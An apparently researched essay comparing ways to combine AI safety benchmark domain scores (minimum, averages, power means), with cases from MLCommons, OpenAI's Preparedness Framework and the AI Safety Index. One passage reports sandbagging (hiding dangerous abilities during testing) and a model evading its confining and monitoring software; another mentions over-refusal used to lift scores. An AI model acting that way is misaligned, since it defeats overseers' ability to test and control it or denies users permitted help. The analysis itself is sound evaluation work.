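Gilda and Gilda argue for the minimum on different grounds. They say some qualities depend on one another, so that a failure in one makes the others worthless. A coherent falsehood is still false, and useful advice on committing a crime is still unsafe. They give the example of a model that scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence. Its mean of 0.79 looks respectable, but fluent and coherent answers are worth little if most are wrong.

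Supporters of grading a model by its weakest domain cite work from neighbouring fields. In experiments by Jacovi and others on models that reason step by step, the lowest confidence at any step predicted failure better than any average over the steps. An algebraic argument starts from the requirement that entering the same piece of evidence twice should not change the result. Among the continuous t-norms, a standard family of formulas for combining claims with "and", only the minimum meets this requirement. Multiplication does not, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. The requirement is sensible for duplicate evidence, but a factuality score and a fluency score are not duplicates.

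For qualities that are in series, even the minimum may be too high. Each of the four scores can be read as the probability that an answer is sound in that respect. The probability that it is sound in all four is 0.41 only if every answer that fails in another respect also fails on factuality. If the failures are independent, it is the product of the four scores, about 0.32. If the failures overlap as little as possible, it is 0.16. The minimum is therefore the best case for qualities in series, though Gilda and Gilda call it the conservative choice, which is true in comparison with the mean.

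It is harder to determine whether the domains of a safety benchmark are in series. Gilda and Gilda's test is whether failure in one dimension undermines the meaning of another. If the dimensions fail independently, as performance in English and in Spanish might, they are parallel and the argument for the minimum does not apply. Most hazard domains look parallel by that test, since leaking private data does not make a model's refusals to write hate speech less meaningful.

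A few dangers do seem able to compromise safety in every other domain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles risks of severe harm, includes an example. A model with strong hacking skills that can also work for long periods without human direction might get around the software that confines and monitors it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce all the other risks. The framework also covers sandbagging, which means doing worse in a safety test than under real conditions. If a model hid dangerous abilities during testing, its reassuring results in every domain would be suspect. A good average across the other domains doesn't offset dangers like these, because the failure undermines the evidence behind the average.

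### Which mistake costs more

If an overall score is too high, people may release or buy a dangerous model, and if it is too low, they may reject a safe one. Gilda and Gilda hold that the first mistake does more harm when safety is at stake, so they recommend using the lowest domain score by default in those cases. They assert this difference in harm without measuring it, but it is hard to dispute for domains such as weapons or suicide.

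Suppose the evidence leaves a probability $p$ that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model costs $L$, and holding back a safe one costs $D$. Holding the model back is the better choice when

$$pL > (1 - p)D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{D}{D + L}$$

If $L$ is 20 times $D$, a probability just under 5% is enough. A good average does not rule out a danger of that size when one domain has a bad score.

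This is a reason for caution. A tester could be cautious by keeping the average and setting a stricter pass mark, but that would fail some models that score well in every domain. With 12 domains, a simple mean of 0.98 is compatible with eleven perfect scores and one of 0.76. To be sure from the mean alone that no domain is below 0.95, the tester would need a pass mark of about 0.996. A model that scored 0.99 in every domain would then fail. Under the minimum rule, a pass mark of 0.95 gives the same assurance and lets that model through.

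A developer can raise the lowest domain score by making the model so cautious that it refuses nearly everything in that domain, including harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. This problem is called over-refusal, and the trial version of MLCommons' benchmark did not test for it.

### The lowest grade in MLCommons' trial version

MLCommons used a minimum rule in v0.5, the 2024 trial version of its AI safety benchmark. The working group considered giving each system its most frequent, highest or lowest grade across the seven domains. It chose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety.

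As in version 1.0, every domain grade except the best depended on a reference model, but the cut-offs for the two worst grades were looser. For each domain, MLCommons compared three leading open models and used the one with the highest violation rate as the reference.

| Grade | Violation rate in the domain |
|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.1% or less |
| Moderate-low | At most half the reference's |
| Moderate | Similar to the reference's |
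| Moderate-high | 2 to 4 times the reference's |
| High | More than 4 times the reference's |

MLCommons tested 13 anonymised systems from 11 providers, all released between March 2023 and February 2024. Under the lowest-grade rule, five were graded high risk, four moderate and four moderate-low, so none got the best grade.

The rule can have affected at most two of the five bad grades. The other three systems were high risk in all seven domains, so MLCommons would have given them the same overall grade if it had used their most frequent grade or even their best one. The rule is more informative about the four systems at the top. Each had at most half the reference's violation rate in every domain, which nobody could have inferred from an average.

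The domain with the lowest grade did not always have the highest violation rate. The reference rates were 0.3% on weapons and 3.0% on sex-related crimes, so a system with rates of 1.3% and 10% would be high risk overall because its weapons rate was more than four times the reference. It would be only moderate-high on sex-related crimes. MLCommons wanted thresholds that could differ between domains, partly because some hazards are much more serious than others. But the reference model reflects how well comparable models perform, not how much harm a violation does. If those models were all bad at refusing requests about weapons, the threshold for weapons would be lenient.

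MLCommons warned readers not to treat these grades as real evidence about safety. In the trial, humans checked too few replies to show how accurate the automated judge was in each domain. This is a particular problem for a minimum rule, because too many mistakes by the judge in just one domain could have determined a system's overall grade.

### OpenAI's highest-category rule

OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), worked in a similar way but measured something different. It covered four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each, mainly according to what the model would enable people to do. The highest risk rating corresponds to the lowest domain score in a benchmark.

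The 2023 document contains no formula for an overall rating, and its sample scorecard only lists the categories. But its rules for release and development in effect depended on a model's worst category. OpenAI would not release a model rated high in any category until safeguards had brought that rating down to medium. A critical rating in any category would stop further development until safeguards had brought it down to high. OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different areas do not necessarily improve at the same speed, so acting when any one category rose would "err on the side of safety".

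The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* stated explicitly that the framework sets a model's overall risk equal to its highest risk in any category. GPT-4o was rated low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, so its overall rating was medium. The evidence for the medium rating was thin. GPT-4o's writing on political topics was not more persuasive than professional writers' text in the twelve comparisons combined, but it was more persuasive in three of them, and those three results determined the model's overall rating.

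A second case shows how much information the rule discards. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rates a later model medium in three categories, low only in cybersecurity, and again medium overall. Anyone who saw only the overall ratings would think the two models were equally risky.

OpenAI dropped the overall rating in its April 2025 framework. It also removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work. This left two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each threshold had its own safeguards. A model that reached High in biology needed strong protection against misuse before release, whereas High in self-improvement required only tighter security. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that Capabilities Reports replaced the old scorecard. The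 first models released under the new framework were o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* records that neither reached High in any category.

OpenAI gave up the single rating but still did not allow compensation between domains, so a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity gets no credit for being harmless in biology. This mattered in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded from early tests of a forthcoming model called Astra that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

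OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. So one category was enough to interrupt work on the whole model, and the remedy was specific to that category. This doesn't show whether the protections were sufficient. OpenAI may also change the system again, since it was already rewriting the framework in August, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

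### Tasks that need two abilities

There is also some experimental evidence that a language model's performance on a mixed task depends mostly on its weakest ability. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported this result in *Law of the Weakest Link*. They named it with Liebig's law in mind and compared it to the barrel.

The CrossEval benchmark has 100 prompts for each of seven abilities: English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, using tools such as a web browser, and handling long documents. Another 700 prompts cover seven pairs of these abilities. For instance, a model asked for the trend in Tokyo's rainfall over the past ten years must search the web and then reason about the numbers. GPT-4o graded the answers of 17 models, using sample answers that human experts had rated.

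Zhong and colleagues found 58 cases in which a model's scores on the two separate abilities differed by more than three points out of 100. In 38 of them, the model scored lower on the combined tasks than on either ability alone. In the other 20, the combined score was between the two but closer to the weaker. With Claude as the judge, the combined scores clustered slightly above the weaker ability's score instead of slightly below it, so the exact position depends on the judge. Under both judges, the stronger ability compensated very little for the weaker one.

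Under a strict minimum, the combined score would equal the score for the weaker ability. Combined scores below both individual scores fit co-limitation better, because each imperfect ability lowers the result. Another possible explanation is that the combined prompts were harder. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty constant, and they managed this almost exactly for reasoning in Spanish, because those prompts were translations of the English reasoning prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 69.3 on reasoning and 72.6 on Spanish, but 64.5 on the translated problems.

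Co-limitation does not explain everything either. Claude 3 Haiku and Reka Flash each had a gap of about six points between their separate scores for image recognition and reasoning. Haiku's combined score was one point below its weaker individual score, while Reka Flash's was 13 points below. Perhaps combining abilities is partly a separate skill that only some models have.

In a rough equivalent of a fertiliser trial, Zhong and colleagues wrote standing instructions designed to improve one ability at a time in Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Haiku was weaker at images than at reasoning. Instructions for images raised its image score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, and its combined score rose by 4.6. Instructions for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points and lowered its image score by 1.0, and its combined score fell by 3.5. Across both models, one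 ability improved while the other declined in ten cases, and in nine of them the combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability.

That is decent evidence for working on the weaker ability first, but it comes from only two models, chosen because their combined scores lagged the most. The sizes of the changes also do not fit a minimum very well. A one-point drop in Haiku's weaker ability should not have lowered its combined score by 3.5 points. With Gemini, the image instructions raised the weaker score by 6.2 points and lowered the other by 3.3. This raised the lower of the two scores by three points, yet the combined score hardly changed.

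CrossEval also measures capability, not safety. Its mixed tasks require two abilities, so weakness in either one holds the model back. But a model can give out a nerve gas recipe even if it protects privacy well. If anything, the result suggests that a weak skill can make a model safer. When a harmful project requires several skills, the model's weakest one may limit how much it can help, and a developer who improves that skill could make the model more dangerous.

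### One bad domain in an otherwise good model

The obvious objection to the minimum rule is that a good model can score poorly because of a single fault. Gilda and Gilda consider a model that excels in nine dimensions out of ten but gets the score of the tenth. They partly concede the objection by treating the minimum as one end of an adjustable family of rules. They mainly ask evaluators to declare which rule they use, with the minimum as the default where safety is critical.

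I think a better reply would start from what the grade is for. A grade doesn't have to include every domain, so a company that wants a program to sort invoices can leave out self-harm and take the minimum over the domains that matter to it. A low grade also isn't permanent. OpenAI originally separated the categories partly to allow narrow remedies instead of broad, disruptive ones, and the release of Astra followed that pattern. A model with nine good domains and one bad one needs work only in that domain, so it is in a much better position than a model that needs work in all ten.

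These replies are convincing for deciding whether to release a model, but less so for choosing between two models. Suppose one model scores 0.99 in nine domains and 0.90 in the tenth, and another scores 0.91 in all ten. The minimum rule ranks the second model higher. But if violations are equally serious in every domain and users spread their requests evenly, the first model violates the standard in 1.9% of its replies and the second in 9%. The second model is slightly safer against a malicious user who targets the worst domain, but it gives other users overall almost five times as many unsafe replies.

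## The case for averaging across domains

Most people ask a chatbot about whatever they need rather than looking for its weakest point, so the harm it does them is the sum of the harm in each domain. An average reflects that sum better than a minimum does. It is also less sensitive to luck in testing, which matters to a buyer who wants a single grade that would come out the same if the test were repeated.

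### Expected harm adds up

The formula for the average harm per request from a malicious user also works for ordinary users:

$$H = \sum_i p_i v_i s_i$$

The only change is that $p_i$ is now domain $i$'s share of everybody's requests, while $v_i$ is still the violation rate there and $s_i$ the average harm per violation. The sum holds even if the model's failures in different domains tend to occur together, because expected values add up regardless. To turn the sum into an average, let $T = \sum_j p_j s_j$ and give each domain the weight $w_i = p_i s_i / T$. Then

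$$H = T \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weights add up to 1, so the sum on the right is a weighted average of the violation rates. $T$ depends on what people ask and how bad violations are, but not on the model. If two models serve the same users, the one with the lower weighted average does less harm, even if its weakest domain is worse.

The table below adds invented usage figures to the four-domain model. Most requests fall in none of the four domains.

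| Domain | Requests per million | Violation rate | Harm per violation | Harm per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Weapons | 20 | 2% | 50 | 20 |
| Privacy | 10,000 | 3% | 2 | 600 |
| Self-harm | 500 | 18% | 5 | 450 |

Privacy violations do the most harm here, although they occur at a sixth of the rate of self-harm violations. Cutting privacy violations from 3% to 1% would prevent 400 units of harm, the same amount as cutting self-harm violations from 18% to 2%. Under the minimum rule, the work on privacy would not raise the score. If harm adds up like this, an improvement in any domain helps, so safety does not follow Liebig's law.

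A weighted average can also give heavy weight to catastrophes. If a weapons violation did 50,000 units of harm instead of 50, weapons would account for 95% of the total, and the average would depend almost entirely on the weapons score, even if another domain scored lower.

The argument assumes that the weights stay fixed. If malicious users move to whichever domain has the weakest safeguards, $p_i$ rises along with $v_i$, and an average based on last year's requests will underestimate the harm. Fixed weights are a reasonable assumption for people who ask about their taxes or health.

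### From test scores to harm in use

To calculate the weights, a tester needs to know how often people make requests in each domain and how much harm a typical violation does there. The violation rates should also come from prompts that resemble real requests. Benchmarks rarely supply any of this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of replies that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

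Yu and colleagues show that usage data can change how a model's weaknesses rank. They took published refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark for 20 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and multiplied each model's failure rate in a category by that category's share of requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. GPT-4o refused 49% of the test prompts about violence and extremism and 50% of those about sexual content, so violence was narrowly its weakest category of the four they compared. But sexual content is far more common in WildChat, so the estimated number of failures is about seven times as high for sexual content as for violence.

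Yu and colleagues say this adjustment leaves the ranking of the models unchanged. That is true within one category, but the ranking by total can change, as it does in their figures for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the smaller of Meta's two Llama 3 models.

| Category | Share of real requests | Opus refuses | Llama refuses | Opus failures per million requests | Llama failures per million requests |
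|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 18,500 | 11,740 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 82.8% | 79.3% | 1,360 | 1,640 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 91.0% | 82.2% | 130 | 250 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 97.8% | 90.0% | 10 | 50 |
| Equal-weight average or total | | 85.1% | 82.9% | 20,000 | 13,680 |

Opus is ahead if the four categories are weighted equally, but weighting them by usage puts Llama ahead. (The minimum rule also favours Llama, but only because Opus is weakest in the most common category.) Accounting for severity as well can put Opus back ahead. It does less harm overall if a failure in any of the other three categories does more than about 15 times as much harm as one involving sexual content. Anyone choosing between these models would need at least a rough estimate of that ratio, which the benchmark does not provide.

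Severity is much harder to estimate than usage. Yu and colleagues estimated the expected cost in dollars for one domain, copyright. They started from a test in which about 0.6% of copyright-related jailbreak attempts succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo, which they rounded to 1%. About 1% of real requests contain a known jailbreak, and they assumed that about one infringement in a thousand leads to a court case. A platform with 1,000 daily users might handle 3.65 million requests a year, and a typical American award is about $31,600. Multiplying the number of requests by these three rates and the award gives an expected cost of around $10,000 a year.

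They offer this as an illustration, not a prediction. An award two standard deviations below the typical one would give about $100, and an award equally far above it would give about $1 million. The central figure is probably too low because it uses the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale. An expected cost requires the ordinary mean, which a few huge awards pull upwards. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary mean is about 13 times as high.

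A tester can measure a domain's violation rate to within a percentage point or so, but may not know the domain's weight to within a factor of ten. This is a serious practical problem for the weighted average, but the minimum rule does not avoid it, because a minimum meant to track harm also needs severity figures. The only extra information the average needs is usage.

### How luck creates a weakest domain

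Every test uses a limited number of prompts, so a model's measured violation rates differ somewhat from its true ones. Averaging across domains largely cancels out these errors, whereas the minimum rule selects the domain where true weakness and bad luck together are worst.

Imagine a model that truly violates the standard 2% of the time in each of ten domains, and testers who use 100 prompts per domain. Each domain will have two violations on average, but some will have none and others four or five. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that a given domain has at most $k$ violations. The worst domain has at most $k$ violations only if all ten do, so

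$$P(\text{worst} \le k) = F(k)^{10}$$

The binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin, gives $F(3) = 0.859$. The chance that all ten domains have three violations or fewer is therefore $0.859^{10}$, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases, at least one domain appears to have a violation rate of 4% or more, twice the true rate. The expected number of violations in the worst domain is

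$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \left(1 - F(k)^{10}\right) \approx 4.4$$

So for a model with no weakest domain, the worst measured rate will average about 4.4%. That rate depends on both the number of domains and the number of prompts.

| Domains, all with a true rate of 2% | Expected worst rate, 100 prompts each | Expected worst rate, 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 2.7% |
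| 20 | 5.0% | 2.9% |

Testers who split their domains more finely will make the same model look worse. The expected pooled average is 2% in every row.

The worst rate also varies more from one test to the next. With ten domains and 100 prompts in each, its standard deviation is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the pooled average. If the testers repeated the test with new prompts, the same domain would come out worst only about one time in ten, so a developer who worked on the "weakest" domain from the first test would be responding to random variation.

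These objections to the minimum apply only when the domain scores are close together. A self-harm violation rate of 18% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so chance could not plausibly produce it from a true rate of 2%. Testers can also use more prompts or report a margin of error for each domain.

More prompts help only if they differ substantially from one another. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* describes a trial benchmark whose developers created 43,090 prompts from 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", by inserting each fragment into a set of templates. If a model tends to treat all the variants of a fragment alike, the margin of error is much wider than it would be for 43,090 independent prompts.

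### MLCommons' change to a pooled grade

The trial version gave each system the lowest of its domain grades. For version 1.0 of AILuminate, MLCommons instead pooled all of a system's replies and based the overall grade on how their violation rate compared with the reference system's. For example, a system earns a Good if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's.

Ghosh and colleagues designed the single overall grade for non-technical people making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release, buy or permit a system. The domain grades are for experts, since different uses involve different hazards, and for developers who want to know where to improve. Someone buying a general-purpose chatbot often cannot predict what employees or customers will ask it, so a broad average is a sensible starting point. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the organisation's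 aim as "a single measure that all systems can be tested against".

The pooled grade is much more stable than the lowest grade would be. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 2% in all 12 domains and the reference's rate is exactly 2% in each, so the system should be graded Good in every domain. With AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per domain, the chance that at least one domain drops to Fair by luck alone is roughly one in five, and a lowest-grade rule would then make the overall grade Fair. With 100 prompts per domain, this would be almost certain. The chance that the pooled grade drops to Fair on 12,000 prompts is practically zero.

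But pooling does not correct errors that lean in one direction. Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the automated judges the largest source of uncertainty in the scores, and the judges flag safe replies as unsafe more often than they miss unsafe ones. Comparing each system with a reference scored by the same judges removes much of this bias. Even so, a result's margin of error can span more than one grade.

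MLCommons does not seem to have published a reason for abandoning the lowest-grade rule. Ghosh and colleagues describe the new method without discussing the old one, and MLCommons gives no explanation in the benchmark's FAQ.

MLCommons did not need to drop the lowest-grade rule to ensure that at least two openly available systems earned a Good or better, which it wanted in order to show that such a grade was achievable. The reference uses the higher of the two best such systems' violation rates, overall and in each domain. Neither system can therefore do worse than the reference in any domain, so both would have earned at least a Good under the lowest-grade rule too. The increase from seven domains to twelve would have made that rule harsher by chance alone, but it is only a guess that this influenced the decision.

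Later versions have kept the pooled grade. Version 1.1 added French with the same bands and the same number of prompts per domain. MLCommons also uses the grading method in a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how far a system's safety falls under attack.

### Prompt counts as hidden weights

A pooled average has weights even if nobody chooses them. If the test has $n_i$ prompts in domain $i$ and $N$ prompts altogether, the pooled violation rate is

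$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N} v_i$$

The share of prompts, $n_i/N$, replaces $w_i$, the weight based on usage and severity in the expected-harm formula, and there is no reason for the two to match.

In the trial version, hate had 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts and weapons had 2,290. A model that failed half the weapons prompts and no others would have had a pooled violation rate of 2.7%, compared with 32% for a model that failed half the hate prompts and no others. Hate had more prompts even though they came from fewer sentence fragments, 100 compared with 110 for weapons. The lowest-grade rule kept these counts from affecting the trial version's overall grades, but they would have badly distorted a pooled grade.

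In version 1.0, every domain has the same number of prompts, so each has a weight of one twelfth. The weights are no longer accidental, but they still imply a judgment about usage and severity. They match expected harm only if $p_is_i$ is the same in every domain, so that rarer violations are proportionally worse. In the WildChat data, requests for sexual content are about 120 times as common as requests about self-harm. If AILuminate's users behaved similarly, equal weights would be right only if a self-harm violation did about 120 times as much harm as a sexual content violation. That might be roughly true, but MLCommons did not choose the weights on that basis.

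Averaging can also still hide a terrible result in a single domain. Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its replies, both overall and on weapons. A model that gave unacceptable help on 350 of the 1,000 weapons prompts, and had no other violations, would have an overall violation rate of 2.9%. This is less than 1.5 times the reference's rate, so its overall grade would be Good. Its weapons grade would be Poor, but a buyer who relied on the overall grade, as MLCommons intends nontechnical buyers to do, might never look at it.

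That is the most damaging objection to AILuminate's rule, but it applies more to the weights than to averaging itself. If the weights realistically reflected the severity of a weapons violation, the same model would get a terrible weighted average. Supporters of averaging can fairly reply that MLCommons should fix the weights, but someone would then have to decide and publish how many missing disclaimers are as bad as one recipe for nerve gas.

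### An averaged grade for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses an average for a different purpose, to grade companies on their safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven independent experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert graded the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

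| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Best domain grade | Worst domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

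If the institute had used the lowest domain grade, six of the nine companies would have received an F. Meta, which failed only one domain, would have had the same grade as Mistral, which failed five. Averaging preserves that difference and gives a company in Meta's position credit for improving in any domain. It also limits the influence of a single harsh reviewer, who could otherwise determine a company's overall grade by failing it in one domain.

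But the top three companies each got their worst grade in existential safety, the institute's term for how well a company is prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. All the other companies got an F in this domain. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a D+ there, offset by better grades in areas such as publishing the instructions it gives its models.

The expected-harm argument gives little support to this kind of compensation. The domain scores are experts' opinions of company practices, not violation rates, and nobody has multiplied them by usage or severity. Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, so a company that improved from a D to a B in information sharing would gain a third of a point, the same as if it had improved from an F to a C in existential safety. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone would not accept that these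 improvements are worth the same. The Future of Life Institute publishes the domain grades alongside the average and lists the poor results in existential safety among its main findings.

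## The case for adjustable rules and separate grades

A tester who finds the mean too forgiving and the minimum too harsh can use a formula that falls between them, or publish the domain scores with no overall score. Both practices are older than AI safety testing. Organisations that rank countries have argued about them for years and have run into several problems that a safety benchmark would face.

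### Choosing how far one domain can make up for another

The power mean is a family of averages with one adjustable number, the exponent $r$. For domain scores $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ it is

$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

With $r = 1$ this is the ordinary mean. Lowering $r$ makes low scores count for more. As $r$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. At $r = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. As $r$ goes to negative infinity, the result approaches the minimum score.

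The example model of Gilda and Gilda scores 0.92 on reasoning, 0.41 on factuality, 0.95 on fluency and 0.88 on coherence.

| Exponent | Name | Overall score | Value of a point of factuality, in points of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.79 | 1 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.70 | 5.4 |
| −5 | | 0.54 | 155 |
| −10 | | 0.47 | about 10,300 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.41 | unlimited |

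The last column is the exchange rate between the model's weakest and strongest scores for small changes, $(0.95/0.41)^{1-r}$. A tester using it to set the exponent would choose a value near −1 if they would give up about five points of fluency for one point of factuality. At −10 the overall score is still 0.06 above the minimum, but the formula allows almost no compensation.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied power means to AI capabilities. Hendrycks and others had scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains and averaged the results, which gave 27% for GPT-4 and 58% for GPT-5. Fourati objected that under this rule a system could look generally intelligent while failing completely at memory or reasoning. Fourati also thought the minimum impractical, because the overall score would change only when the weakest domain improved. The paper therefore averaged the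 power mean over every exponent from −1 to 1, which gave 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that they are closer to the models' results on hard reasoning tests, such as the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason to expect percentages on two different tests to agree.

GPT-5 also scored zero at storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. This figure depends heavily on the replacement value. With one zero among ten domains, a replacement 10,000 times larger would multiply the result by $10{,}000^{1/10}$, or about 2.5, raising it to about 40%. *When Agents Fail* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, keeps zeros, so one zero makes its index zero. It also includes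 an arithmetic version for comparison.

Safety scores usually have the opposite problem, because they cluster near 1, where moderate exponents hardly change the result. The four-domain model from the first section scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.82. Its arithmetic mean is 0.940, geometric mean 0.937 and harmonic mean 0.934, so all three rank it above the rival that scores 0.93 in every domain. The rival leads only when the exponent is below about −2.4. A tester who wants a moderate exponent to matter can apply the formula to violation rates instead, using exponents above 1 so that high rates count for more. With an exponent of 2, violation rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 18% combine to 9.2%, which is worse than the rival's 7%.

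### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its formula

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and the European Commission's research centre, 2008) recommends geometric means to people who want to limit compensation without ruling it out. It compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also gives the uneven country a strong reason to improve its weakest indicators. Raising one of its scores from 1 to 2 increases its overall score by 19%, while raising one of the even country's scores from 6 to 7 increases its overall score by only 4%.

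Two years later the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made this change to its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. UNDP's *Report of the United Nations Development Programme on statistics of human development* (2010) explains that the aim was to make it harder for a high score in one dimension to make up for a low one in another. The change had little effect on most countries. China's three scores were 0.847, 0.589 and 0.584, so its index was 0.663 instead of the 0.673 an arithmetic mean would have given. UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* describes the effect on countries' ranks as moderate.

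The economist Martin Ravallion found a more serious effect. Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income needed to keep the index constant if life expectancy falls by a year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Ravallion calculated that the switch to a geometric mean had lowered this price in all but eight of 169 countries. The price was about $9,000 in the richest countries and 51 cents in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year would have raised the country's score on the index.

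This happened because a geometric mean is most sensitive to whichever component is closest to zero. Zimbabwe's average income was barely above the $163 a year that UNDP had chosen as the zero point of its income scale, so a few extra cents raised its income score by a large proportion. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a defence of the new formula from NYU's Development Research Institute, treats this sensitivity as the purpose of the change: the less a country has of something, the more it gains from an improvement. The general principle is reasonable, but Ravallion objected to the prices that the formula produced, and he suspected that UNDP had not properly considered whether they were acceptable.

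A safety benchmark that uses a geometric mean would have the same weakness, because testers choose where zero falls on the scale. A domain score of 0 normally means that every reply violates the standard. Testers who consider a score of 0.80 already intolerable could stretch the scale so that 0.80 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1.

| | Scores 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.82 | Scores 0.93 throughout |
|---|---|---|
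| Geometric mean, original scale | 0.937 | 0.930 |
| Geometric mean, stretched scale | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic mean, stretched scale | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Minimum, stretched scale | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Stretching the scale reverses the ranking under the geometric mean. It cannot do so under the arithmetic mean or the minimum, as long as the testers stretch every domain's scale the same way. Anyone who publishes a geometric mean of safety scores therefore has to justify the choice of both the exponent and the zero point.

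### When every domain has to hold

Multiplying the domain scores without taking a root gives the product rule, the counterpart of the Mitscherlich-Baule formula for crops. Suppose a system is safe only if its safeguards hold in all ten domains, and they hold in each with an independent probability of 0.98. The chance that all ten hold is

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

The minimum would be 0.98. Under the product rule, raising any domain's score by 1% raises the product by 1%, whichever domain it is.

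On any one test, the product ranks models in the same order as the geometric mean. But the product shrinks as testers add domains. If every domain scores 0.98, the product is 0.82 with ten domains and 0.67 with twenty. This drop is appropriate if the ten added domains cover new ways for the system to fail, but not if the testers have merely split each old domain in two.

The product rule also needs the probability that a model will get through a period of use without a serious failure in each domain, and benchmarks don't measure this. A domain score of 0.98 means that the model handled 98% of the test prompts safely. Over thousands of real requests in that domain, such a model is practically certain to fail at some point. A hospital that would have to withdraw its chatbot after one serious failure therefore can't multiply domain scores to find the chance of getting through a year without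 one.

### Weights that depend on rank

Gilda and Gilda propose another adjustable family, the ordered weighted average. The tester sorts the scores from highest to lowest, $d_{(1)} \ge \cdots \ge d_{(n)}$, and attaches weights to the positions rather than to particular domains:

$$\text{OWA} = \sum_i w_i\, d_{(i)}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (n-i)\,w_i$$

The weights add up to 1, and $\rho$ measures how pessimistic they are. If all the weight is on the lowest score, $\rho = 1$ and the combined score is the minimum. If it is all on the highest, $\rho = 0$ and the combined score is the maximum. Equal weights give $\rho = 0.5$ and the mean. Gilda and Gilda accept values of $\rho$ below 1 for routine evaluations, as long as evaluators publish them.

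But publishing $\rho$ is not enough, because many sets of weights have the same $\rho$. All three sets in this table have a $\rho$ of 0.75.

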